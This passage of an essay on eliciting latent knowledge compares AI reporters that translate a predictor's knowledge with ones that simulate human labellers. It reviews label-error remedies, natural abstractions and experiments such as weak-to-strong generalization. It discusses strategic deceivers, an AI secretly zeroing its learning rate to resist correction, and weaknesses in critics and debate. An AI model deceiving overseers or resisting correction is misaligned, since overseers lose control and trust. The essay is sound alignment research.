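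| Simulator's probability for the wrong label | Saved on 1,000 errors | Lost on false alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,000 bits | 560 bits | 3,440 bits |
| 0.1 | 1,000 bits | 700 bits | 300 bits |

Predicting people's mistakes only weakly therefore helps the simulator much less than the formula suggests. In the Game of Life example with patterns of 100 cells, the translator was 19,500 bits shorter than the simulator, based on invented figures. At the same error rate, the simulator would need about 5.7 million labels to make up that difference if it predicted errors well, and about 65 million if it predicted them only weakly.

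A third kind of rule is a translator with exceptions. If the labellers' only regular mistake is to overlook objects behind other objects, a reporter could give the predictor's information about everything else and leave those objects out. It would copy the mistakes as well as the simulator does, without a model of the rest of human reasoning, and it might still report that a video feed was faked. So training on predictable errors rewards copying them, but it favours a complete simulator only if the errors are so varied that a model of the labeller is shorter than a list of exceptions.

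The translator may also pick up human errors from the way it links words to facts. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to Christiano's post, considers a translator that saves space by reusing this link from the predictor's model of people. If that model includes human biases, the simplest way to reuse the link may be to copy the mistakes too, and the supposedly honest translator would then behave like the simulator.

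### Which mistakes count

If errors were random, the best any rule could do would be to assign every question the same small chance of error, so $q=d$ and the gain would be zero. To gain from errors, a model has to predict which questions people will get wrong, not just what they usually believe. A simulator that assumed people were right about everything they could see would match all the correct labels but, like the translator, miss the mistaken ones.

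*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is partly out of sight. The person checks the video later and misses it again. If the model has not detected the chair, both reporters give the person's count and neither is penalised. If the model has detected the chair but does not predict that people would overlook it, both give the higher count and both are penalised. The label favours the simulator only if the model has detected the chair and predicts the oversight.

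How much capability this takes depends on the mistake. Predicting that someone will misread a particular reflection may take a detailed understanding of human vision, but a fairly weak model could learn and exploit labellers' preference for long answers by counting words. It would probably learn this bias as an exception, since it could not yet simulate the labeller's reasoning.

A small experiment supports the distinction between random and patterned errors. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy on clean test questions by 3.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they instead used the wrong option that earlier models most often confused with the right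 one. Random errors in 10% of the labels did not detectably lower accuracy.

Each of these noise results comes from a single run on synthetic data. Khan and Misri also used the test questions to identify the confusable options, which may have exaggerated the difference. But real disagreements between labellers seem to have some pattern too. A second AI labeller disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of the test questions, and in 16 of the 33 disagreements over named options, it picked the confusable one.

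### Tolerating mistakes and removing them

Christiano and colleagues would start by loosening the penalty. A model that has to reproduce human answers exactly is rewarded for knowing a labeller's arbitrary habits, even when the labeller makes no mistake. So they would generate a second answer to each question and penalize the first only if it is unambiguously worse. An honest answer should then almost never be penalized. But a forecast is seldom unambiguously wrong. If the diamond stays in the room, a person can't easily call "10% likely to stay" clearly worse than "90%". They think developers could get around this, for example by drawing many samples from the model to estimate its probabilities.

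A forgiving penalty doesn't help when a labeller is confident and mistaken. A labeller who is sure the diamond is safe will judge the answer "gone" to be clearly worse. One proposal is to train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong. The labeller can then decline to judge, and the question is dropped from training. This can happen often, as long as enough questions remain on which people are justifiably confident.

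The critic is the most promising of these proposals because it relies on the same capability that creates the problem. A model can exploit an error only if it can predict both the truth and the human judgment, and a model that can do this knows enough to point out the error. The difficulty is getting the critic to use this knowledge honestly. Christiano and colleagues concede that a sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything. They hope to prevent this with methods such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge.

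*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives further reasons for caution about AI critics, although it is about AI systems that do safety research. Optimization concentrates those systems' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. AIs that share weights, data and training methods may also make correlated errors, so a critic built from the same model as the reporter could have the same blind spots. Gaps in the model's knowledge would be fairly harmless here, since neither reporter could exploit them, but a shared habit of agreeing with people would be harmful.

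Developers could also look for the few labels that do the most harm. If a handful of examples causes training to produce the simulator instead of the translator, those examples should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers when the two disagree. Influence functions estimate how much a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more, so developers could use them to find suspicious labels, then discard them or check them more carefully.

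In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on human preferences between chatbot answers. They flipped some labels to favour longer answers and others to favour flattering ones, then ranked the labels by estimated influence. A flipped label ranked above an unflipped one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% by chance. In the original data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

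This is useful for cleaning a dataset but far from enough to remove every error. The method also needed a small set of trusted examples that were free of the bias in question. Fifty were enough, but someone had to know which bias to look for, which in honesty training means knowing in advance what kinds of mistakes people make.

*REALM* (2026) instead estimates each labeller's reliability during fine-tuning, so that the model learns fewer of the weaker labellers' errors. This should work best when labellers make different mistakes, and it can do little about an illusion that fools all of them.

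### Whether mistakes are the easier problem

Christiano and colleagues spend little of their report on label errors because they see many ways to remove or tolerate them, whereas a bias towards the simulator looks more like a fundamental obstacle. They also argue that solving the bias problem would help somewhat with label errors, because if training favours the translator when the labels are perfect, it will still do so when they are very slightly imperfect. In the calculation above, training could still favour a translator that is 4,000 bits shorter despite about 1,000 well-predicted errors, or somewhat more after counting false alarms. If the simulator is the shorter rule, cleaning the data cannot make training favour the translator, which is a good reason to study inductive bias first.

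However, the size of the margin is unknown, and they consider the possibility of having to collect a billion labels without a single error. They think realistic care and paranoia may achieve an error rate of about one in a billion, though this may be too expensive to do for every label. If 10,000 labels were enough to train the translator, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would do, but they expect the translator to need a lot of data in the hardest cases. They also warn that some ways of learning from fewer labels, such as sharing weights with the predictor, could favour the simulator.

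People can certainly label much more accurately than they did in the preference data that Min and colleagues checked, especially if they answer only questions they are sure of. It would be much harder to show that they had reached one error in a billion. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, an auditor would have to check about three billion labels and find no errors, using a method more reliable than the labellers. If the auditor shares the labellers' illusions, the labels will pass the check whatever their true error rate is.

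Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran into the same difficulty when they tried to make debate tolerate human error. Their paper *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people answer at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. It lets one debater overrule that share of the human answers, so the other can win only with an argument that would hold up despite those errors. But trained debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people err far more often than usual. A reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without the true answers. One reply was that, in some cases, larger teams with more time and expertise could supply better answers to compare against.

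Honesty training is less exposed to such steering because developers choose the questions. They can also avoid collecting labels where a strong adversary is trying to mislead people, as *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* suggests. The claim that errors are the easier problem to solve is therefore convincing for rare slips and for mistakes that a second labeller would catch. It is much weaker for mistakes that nearly everyone makes with confidence, because these are the easiest for a model to predict and, of the proposed remedies, only an honest critic is likely to expose them.

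## The case that honesty training will last longer

Christiano and colleagues think that people who are optimistic about AI alignment tend to assume one of two things, often without saying so. Some assume that getting a model to report what it knows will be easy however intelligent it becomes, perhaps because training on questions people can answer confidently will generalise to harder ones. Others expect trouble with superintelligent systems but think developers can make do with weaker ones for a while, training them on tasks that break down into pieces people can follow and then using them to help solve the problem. Nobody Christiano and colleagues had spoken to was content to leave the problem unsolved forever, because that would mean trusting AIs to build a complicated factory in Tanzania when no person could tell whether it made drones designed to kill everyone.

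Another reason for hope, from the appendices of the same report, is that developers may be able to find simple simulators and train them away. The lasting failure would then be strategic deception by models with goals of their own. Someone who believes this can accept nearly all the arguments that honesty training produces a simulator and still not worry much about it.

### Why reporting might come naturally

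The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault before anyone asks about the diamond. A reporter could put that result into words instead of inferring it from the footage as a labeller would. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues thought direct translation might be "the most natural way to answer questions".

A footnote in Christiano and colleagues' report gives some reason to think a translation exists. The predictor makes good predictions because parts of its model correspond to things in the world, and the labeller's model, to the extent that it works, works for the same reason. A translator could therefore map the predictor's variables to the world, and then map the world to the labeller's variables. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define these mappings precisely, or even say why anyone should expect them to exist.

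They also suggest that people might recognize the right translation. Suppose aliens were running our universe as a simulation and gave us the code, along with a program that turned it into video of us walking and talking. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but with the code we could try matching its parts to familiar objects, and the right match might become obvious within a few years.

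Our ability to recognise an honest answer when we see one doesn't help gradient descent much, though, because only the loss and the inductive bias guide it. If that bias favours short rules, how likely training is to produce the translator depends on how far the predictor's concepts have diverged from ours.

### Whether capable learners share our concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks an AI's concepts may not move far from human ones. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposes that the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

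An abstraction, in this sense, is a short summary of a system that keeps what matters elsewhere and drops the rest. If $X$ is the full state of one system and $Y$ is the state of another system far away, then $f(X)$ is a good abstraction when

$$P(Y\mid X)\approx P\big(Y\mid f(X)\big),$$

so that someone who knew every detail of $X$ could predict $Y$ hardly any better than someone who knew only the summary. One of Wentworth's examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. A thousand balls take 6,000 numbers to describe exactly, three for each ball's position and three for its velocity. Any small uncertainty about these numbers grows with every collision until they are useless for prediction. What survives is the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box.

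According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, the summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. All three claims seem fairly plausible for the diamond. Its presence in the vault affects the owner, the insurer, the thief and everyone they deal with, while the exact arrangement of its carbon atoms affects almost nobody. If the claims are true, a capable predictor would represent the diamond's location however much else it represented, and the translator could stay short as the predictor grew.

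*What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (2022) describes this as one of the main intended uses of the idea. If the things people recognise are natural abstractions, researchers could search a predictor's model for natural abstractions and expect to find structure that people can understand. It also warns that the framework is still under development. A year earlier, Wentworth wrote that researchers lacked even the tools to test the hypothesis, and planned to build them. The plan was to simulate realistic systems, compute which information carries over a distance, check whether it matches human concepts, and train various models in the same environments to see whether they learn it.

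One commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguished the claim that some abstractions are useful from the claim that only one set of them is natural. Science provides plenty of evidence that some are useful. For example, a dozen or so variables are enough to predict how fast a sled goes down a hill. But competing schools of thought describe the same phenomena in different terms, and some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. People today may lack concepts that would be just as basic to a capable AI. The commenter was still optimistic about the research, partly because a model that learns to predict the English captions of pictures has to learn the concepts in the captions.

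Another reader described traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge in case of trouble, although sometimes it did not exist. The navigators had extreme difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. This looks like a real ontology mismatch between people with the same kind of brain. Yet both groups could presumably have agreed on whether a canoe had reached land, and most of the questions that Christiano and colleagues care about are similarly plain. Concepts can probably differ a good deal before such questions become hard to translate.

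Wentworth replied that different minds need not use all the same abstractions. People on an island near the equator, for example, may never need a concept of snow. He claimed that natural abstractions are discrete, with gaps between them, so pointing roughly at one is enough to pick it out unambiguously. This would explain how people learn what others mean by a word from a modest number of examples.

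Christiano and colleagues are less sure that the gaps will fall in convenient places. They imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what individual people want or believe. A translation to questions about individuals would exist, but the AI might never have needed it. It would still be good at predicting what individuals say, which is what a simulator needs. They worry most about useful models of the world that people have no language to describe. For example, they mention that an AI's heuristics for thinking might be interwoven with its beliefs. They suspect that optimistic stories about AI cognition are "lacking in imagination", though they also find those stories plausible.

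The hypothesis also has a gap that would remain even if the predictor had no alien concepts. What a labeller believes about the diamond is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, because it determines whether the labeller calls the police, and the effects of that spread as widely as the effects of the theft. A capable predictor should therefore represent both where the diamond is and where people think it is. Discreteness doesn't help training choose between these concepts, because both fit every easy clip. If Wentworth is right, the translator needn't become enormously long, which removes one of the main arguments that training would select the simulator. Training would still have to select the concept of where the diamond is over the concept of where people think it is.

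### What a low loss leaves open

Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since the labels come from human judgment. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the kind of reasoning that would conclude from this that training will eventually produce the simulator. Turner compares the loss function to a chisel that cuts computations into the network one adjustment at a time and doesn't have to look like the finished statue.

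Turner gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't particularly value lifted paws, but the treat makes the dog more likely to do something on the way to standing. Similarly, a training signal can produce a behaviour without being an accurate description of it.

The essay is mainly about what an AI will come to value, but the argument also applies to honesty training. Suppose a model already tracks the diamond well but has only a crude idea of how labellers think. It answers the easy clips by reading off the diamond's position, and because the labels agree, each training update strengthens the link from position to answer. Later it may learn to predict labellers very well, but by then it gets nearly every training question right, so there is little loss left to push it towards simulation.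 The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the model learns things, and knowing which reporters achieve a perfect score isn't enough to predict it.

Turner also argues that the brain's reward system shapes what people care about, but that people don't simply pursue its signals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts on values that past rewards helped to form, though he can hardly expect more reward for doing so. So a learner can end up with values quite different from those that would maximize its training signal.

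Pessimists can accept all of this and reply that it gives no reason to expect the translator in particular, because a learner that departs from its training signal can do so in many ways. Turner agrees that the central difficulty is controlling how an AI generalises, and doubts that researchers will have a precise theory of generalisation in time. In an imagined dialogue in the essay, Turner discusses rewarding an AI whenever it makes a person smile. Turner claims only that nobody has shown this must fail, and concedes that not knowing how a scheme would fail doesn't protect against the failure.

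The order of learning may also favour the simulator. Developers usually start honesty training with a language model that can already predict much of what people would say. The adjustments then strengthen whichever link the model is already using to answer, either the one from the diamond or the one from the labeller's beliefs. Which link it uses could vary with something as minor as how developers word the question.

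Predictable mistakes in the labels further weaken Turner's objection. A few might have little effect on a well-established translator, but if they continue, every adjustment they cause pushes the model away from being a translator, regardless of what it learned first.

I think the objection is logically correct but helps the optimist only a little. We can't conclude that training will produce a simulator just because a simulator would score perfectly, but the same is true of the translator.

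 Either outcome needs evidence about what training actually does.

### Simulators as the easier failure to fix

In an appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI with unrealistically little time to prepare. They would use many imperfect methods at once, including several reporters trained in different ways and some extremely careful labels. They think this could plausibly work for ontology mismatch and other straightforward cases, but they expect the same methods to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that optimize internally.

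Honesty training should work better against simple simulators, because they do nothing to protect the rule they use to answer. A tester who compares two nearly identical plans, one with clumsy tampering and one with concealed tampering, may see the simulator's answer change only because the tampering is easier to see in one of them. If somebody knows the truth about the concealed case, perhaps because they staged it, developers can add that case to the training data with a correct label that contradicts the old rule.

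A learned optimizer is harder to deal with. This is a trained model that runs a search of its own, for instance for a plan or for another model. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that identifies the objects in a scene and then trains a small special-purpose model to simulate them quickly. The small model may contain information that the rest of the system lacks. To report that information, the reporter would have to train an inner reporter on the spot for that one input.

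The reporter then faces the same problem as the developers. It could look for an inner reporter that translates or for one that answers as a human would, and both would do equally well on the training questions. The developers work hard to get the translator because they care about the difference, but a reporter shaped only to achieve a low loss has no reason to do the same. Christiano and colleagues call the bad outcome a "meta-human-simulator".

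In their other example, the predictor uses an inner model of the world to choose the reasoning steps, such as what to write on a scratchpad, that it expects to lead to the lowest loss. A powerful system of this kind can probably tell whether an input could have appeared in training, a distinction that a bare simulator never makes. The best-scoring answer is also the right one when the input could have appeared in training, but otherwise the system's answer doesn't affect any score, and Christiano and colleagues think it may well generalise badly.

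They are very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from ontology mismatch, which might account for 50% of it or only 5%. In a footnote, they suggest that their methods may already be close to handling the mismatch, and that most of the complications come from learned optimization. They also say that Christiano first became interested in the subject because of a more ominous case, in which training produces a competent system that pursues its own ends.

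However, a learned optimizer is not necessarily deceptive. The system that trains a bad inner reporter is not aiming to mislead anyone, and its answers are still simulated human answers. The appendix therefore gives more support to the claim that internal optimization will persist despite the simple remedies than to the claim that deception is the only failure that will persist.

Turner adds a reason to think goals make the problem harder to correct. A superintelligent AI that didn't want further training to change it "could just secretly set its learning rate to zero", and the labels would then have no effect. Turner concludes that developers should focus on early and middle training, when supervision is easier. That fits the hope that they can correct simple failures while models are still weak, although Turner doesn't discuss human simulators.

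### How a simulator differs from a deceiver

| | Human simulator | Strategic deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities needed | Predicting what labellers would conclude, well enough for the training questions | The same, plus pursuing a goal and judging when a false answer would help |
| Does the answer depend on a goal? | No | Yes, so it may tell the truth whenever a lie wouldn't help |
| What happens when the labeller gets better evidence? | The answer changes to what the labeller would now conclude | It may admit what the evidence exposes, hide something else or interfere with the evidence |
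| Would it resist correction? | No, but it may turn into a simulator of a better-informed labeller | Possibly, since correction could remove its goal |

Suppose a second camera would let labellers see 60 of the 100 thefts they had missed. A simulator that takes the new footage into account will report those 60 and call the diamond safe in the other 40. A deceiver that wants the thefts to succeed might do the same, because denying a visible theft would expose the deception. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to keep the evidence fixed and change what the system stands to gain, which would not affect the simulator's answers.

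The deceiver can also draw on more knowledge than the simulator. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter that learned to reason for itself on human-level questions won't become good at harder ones. A simulator's false answers therefore don't depend on the hidden facts. A deceiver can use everything the predictor knows to choose which facts to hide, so its false answers are rarer and more damaging.

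### Where the two hopes conflict

Optimists about generalisation doubt that training on good labels will produce simulators. People who worry mainly about deception can accept that it often will, but doubt that this matters much because developers can fix it. An experiment in which good labels produced a simulator would count against the optimists' view, but not much against the other view if a modest change to the training fixed the problem. If honesty generalised well in every model that researchers tested, the optimists could claim support, but people worried about deception could reply that none of those models had a reason to lie.

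The repair argument also has a weakness, because developers can correct a simulator only where someone eventually learns the truth. They can stage thefts that fool one labeller, but not thefts that rely on physics no person understands. Until developers correct it, a simulator can let harmful plans through without any intent to deceive.

Christiano and colleagues expect that a real solution to the simulator problem would probably also apply directly to models that behave well in training to serve a later goal, because both problems require a training method that prefers an honest policy to a dishonest one with the same loss. Developers who have only patched the simulators they caught will still lack such a method when a model has goals of its own.

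## Experiments on which rule training selects

Researchers can't test honesty training on questions that people can't answer, because they don't know the correct answers to check the model against. Instead, they build a smaller version of the problem, in which they know the answers but keep them out of the training data. A weak AI model often takes the human labeller's place. If a stronger model trained on the weak model's labels becomes more accurate than those labels, it must be using knowledge of its own. If it repeats the weak model's mistakes, it is behaving more like a simulator.

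Most of the experiments use flawed labels, so a model that reports honestly matches the labels less well than one that copies the labeler. Training then produces honest reporting only if copying is hard to learn, or if training ends before the model has learned it.

### A weak model in the labeller's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model, which they call the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers and treated its accuracy as the ceiling for the student.

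Their main measure is "performance gap recovered", or PGR. If $A$ stands for accuracy on new questions, then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{supervisor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{supervisor}}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 70% of questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that did as well as a student trained on correct answers would score 1.

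The models came from the GPT-4 family and had learned only to predict text before the experiments. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task: 22 standard language tests with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles where the model has to find the best move, and reward modelling, or predicting which of several chatbot replies a person preferred.

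| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training | Effect of using a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where student and supervisor were close in size | Recovers less |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

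Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is possible because a student already understands the task from its earlier training. The labels only have to indicate which of its existing concepts to use, rather than teach it what a positive film review is. This resembles Wentworth's claim that pointing roughly at a natural concept is enough to pick it out. Another result from Burns and colleagues also fits this explanation. The PGR in reward modelling rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when students first practised predicting the text of the chatbot replies, without seeing which ones people preferred.

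Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tests still more by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, training a chain of models helped, with each one labelling data for a somewhat larger one. No method worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

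### How many mistakes the students copied

PGR doesn't reveal how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student copied. For yes-or-no questions, let $e$ be the share of questions that the supervisor gets wrong, $c$ the share of those mistakes that the student copies, and $o$ the share of correct labels that the student contradicts. Then

$$A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{supervisor}}=e(1-c)-(1-e)\,o.$$

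Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of questions, and the student copies 60% of those mistakes and contradicts 5% of the correct labels. The student gains 12 points of accuracy from the mistakes it avoids and loses 3.5 from those it adds. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is 0.43, which looks respectable even though the student copies most of the supervisor's mistakes. In the SmartVault, $c$ would be the important number, because the labeller's mistakes are the thefts that nobody noticed.

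Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. In many cases, students given ordinary training agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

The copying also grew during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tests and 5 points in reward modelling, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. This supports Turner's point that the order of learning matters, since students seem to learn the intended concept first and learn to copy the supervisor later. It also fits the break-even calculation, in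 which copying becomes more advantageous as the number of labels grows. Burns and colleagues would expect unlimited data to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it receives. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This is likely because a small model's mistakes come from gaps in its abilities, and the student's earlier training didn't teach it where those gaps are. A larger student is better at finding the right answer but may be hardly any better at predicting a small model's mistakes, so honest reporting becomes easier relative to copying.

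### Making the supervisor easy to copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether their students had avoided imitating their supervisors because imitation was difficult. The supervisor was a simple classifier that received only the first few hundred of the internal numbers a language model computes when it processes a science question. The student received all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones.

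In this set-up, the student hardly improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, some of which they flipped at random to keep the error rate the same. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to copy. The student filtered out the random errors, but only reached roughly the supervisor's own accuracy. It had learned what the supervisor would have said without the noise, just as a human simulator would learn the answers a labeller meant to give, despite occasional slips in entering them.

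The same dependence appeared in language tests that used sets of labels with equal error rates but different patterns of mistakes. PGR varied widely between the sets. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, students started copying the mistakes much sooner than with a real supervisor. When the mistakes were random, accuracy often kept rising throughout training.

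In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with around 0.8, and results varied so much between tasks that 0.046 is hard to distinguish from zero.

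A student in this test only has to copy a word from the question, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned to simulate a supervisor whose answer it couldn't see. But simulating that supervisor could be almost as easy as copying a word if the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people, as Christiano and colleagues feared.

Burns and colleagues give the same warning about their main results. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas the students in their experiments had no prior training in predicting small models. Copying may therefore be a bigger problem with human labellers than it was in those experiments. The finding about larger students may not carry over either, because larger models could become better at predicting people as well as at the task.

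They also worried that the students had probably read human discussions of similar questions, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. To check this, they used AlexNet, an image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise models that had learned only from unlabelled images. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%, and another reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. Knowledge can apparently be brought out even if a student has never seen anyone state it. But these students had not learned to predict AlexNet either, so the test doesn't address the worry about copying.

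### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a student learns more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes from its own. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is.

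One experiment paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tests with a version of the confidence loss. Students improved less on tasks where they were more similar to the supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in accuracy between the two models explained much of this, and adjusting for them weakened the correlation to −0.35.

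Averaged over all runs, supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, trained students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, a PGR of about 0.46. The closest thing to a knowledge gap in the experiment is the set of questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right. Students answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they repeated the supervisor's mistake at most 28.1% of the time.

The correlation is limited evidence about simulation, because a student that already shares its supervisor's mistakes has no better knowledge to report on those questions and would gain little even if it were perfectly honest. Goel and colleagues also note that they haven't shown similarity causes the smaller gains, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities.

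Theory gives a clearer reason to expect copying to matter. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which a student surpasses its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and the gain correlates with how badly it fits them. The formula for $c$ and $o$ also implies that a student that never contradicts its supervisor can't be more accurate than it. If models get better at fitting human mistakes, this source of improvement will shrink.

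Similarity between models also matters when labellers have AI help. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. Using a critic from another developer may therefore do little to avoid shared mistakes, and agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is true.

### Correct labels on easy questions

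Christiano and colleagues were most concerned about the case where the labels contain no errors. Researchers can approximate this case by training a model on easy questions with correct labels and testing it on hard ones. They call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings are based on how well people do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cut-off, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to 1500 or higher, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. On the language tests, including harder training examples generally helped, but large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

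The chess result is equally consistent with a model that has learned to play like a modest human player and one that has had no practice at long combinations. Easy-to-hard tests often have this ambiguity, because a wrong answer to a hard question could come from a bad rule or a lack of ability. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a model that definitely knows the answer and a second rule that gives a specific, predictable wrong answer.

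Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with both properties. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. For sums, Bob accepted answers whose first digit was one too high, and for capitals, he took the most populous city in a region to be its capital. They trained 96 quirky models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

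The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activity and so act as very simple reporters. The training questions were easy and contained Alice's name. On these questions, the truth and the model's next words were the same, so either rule would fit. The researchers then applied the probes to hard questions with Bob's name, where the model had the correct answer internally but was about to output a different one.

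Most of the probes followed the truth. The researchers scored them by how often they ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. It recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores, and 89% when it wasn't also tested on harder questions. Probes on larger base models recovered more.

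A model processes text in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while some probes on later layers tracked what the model was about to say. A probe could have learned either rule, since both fitted the training data, and the choice of layer helped decide which one it learned. Probes trained on Bob's labels also failed to follow the model's output when the name changed to Alice. This suggests the model was still working out Bob's answer when it was about to give the right one.

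This is the most direct evidence that a reporter trained on correct labels can turn out honest, but Bob is a weak stand-in for a human labeller. His mistakes follow one simple rule per topic, whereas a labeller's beliefs about a scene depend on a large body of knowledge. The researchers had also trained the models on the correct answers, so the truth was probably easier to find than it would be in a model that had worked it out unaided. And a linear probe can't build a simulator of its own, so it could only find one that the model already contained.

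A result from Burns and colleagues suggests that ordinary students also keep an internal representation of the truth. A probe trained on correct answers was right 72% of the time on models without any task training, and 78% of the time on models trained on a weak supervisor's flawed labels. Training on correct answers throughout gave 82%. So a student can copy some of its supervisor's mistakes while its internal representation of the truth becomes easier to read.

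Later methods are designed to use such knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, checks that they affect the model's answers, and then extracts the knowledge without changing the model's weights. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model that can draw on the model's internal states. These methods may help catch a simulator, but they don't show how often ordinary honesty training would produce one.

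### Training without labels

If copying labels is the problem, developers could try to find the truth inside a model without using any. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a way to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives a model the same question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a probe that treats the two as opposites. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true, the loss is

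$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second rules out a probe that always answers 0.5. On ten language datasets, the method was more accurate than asking the model.

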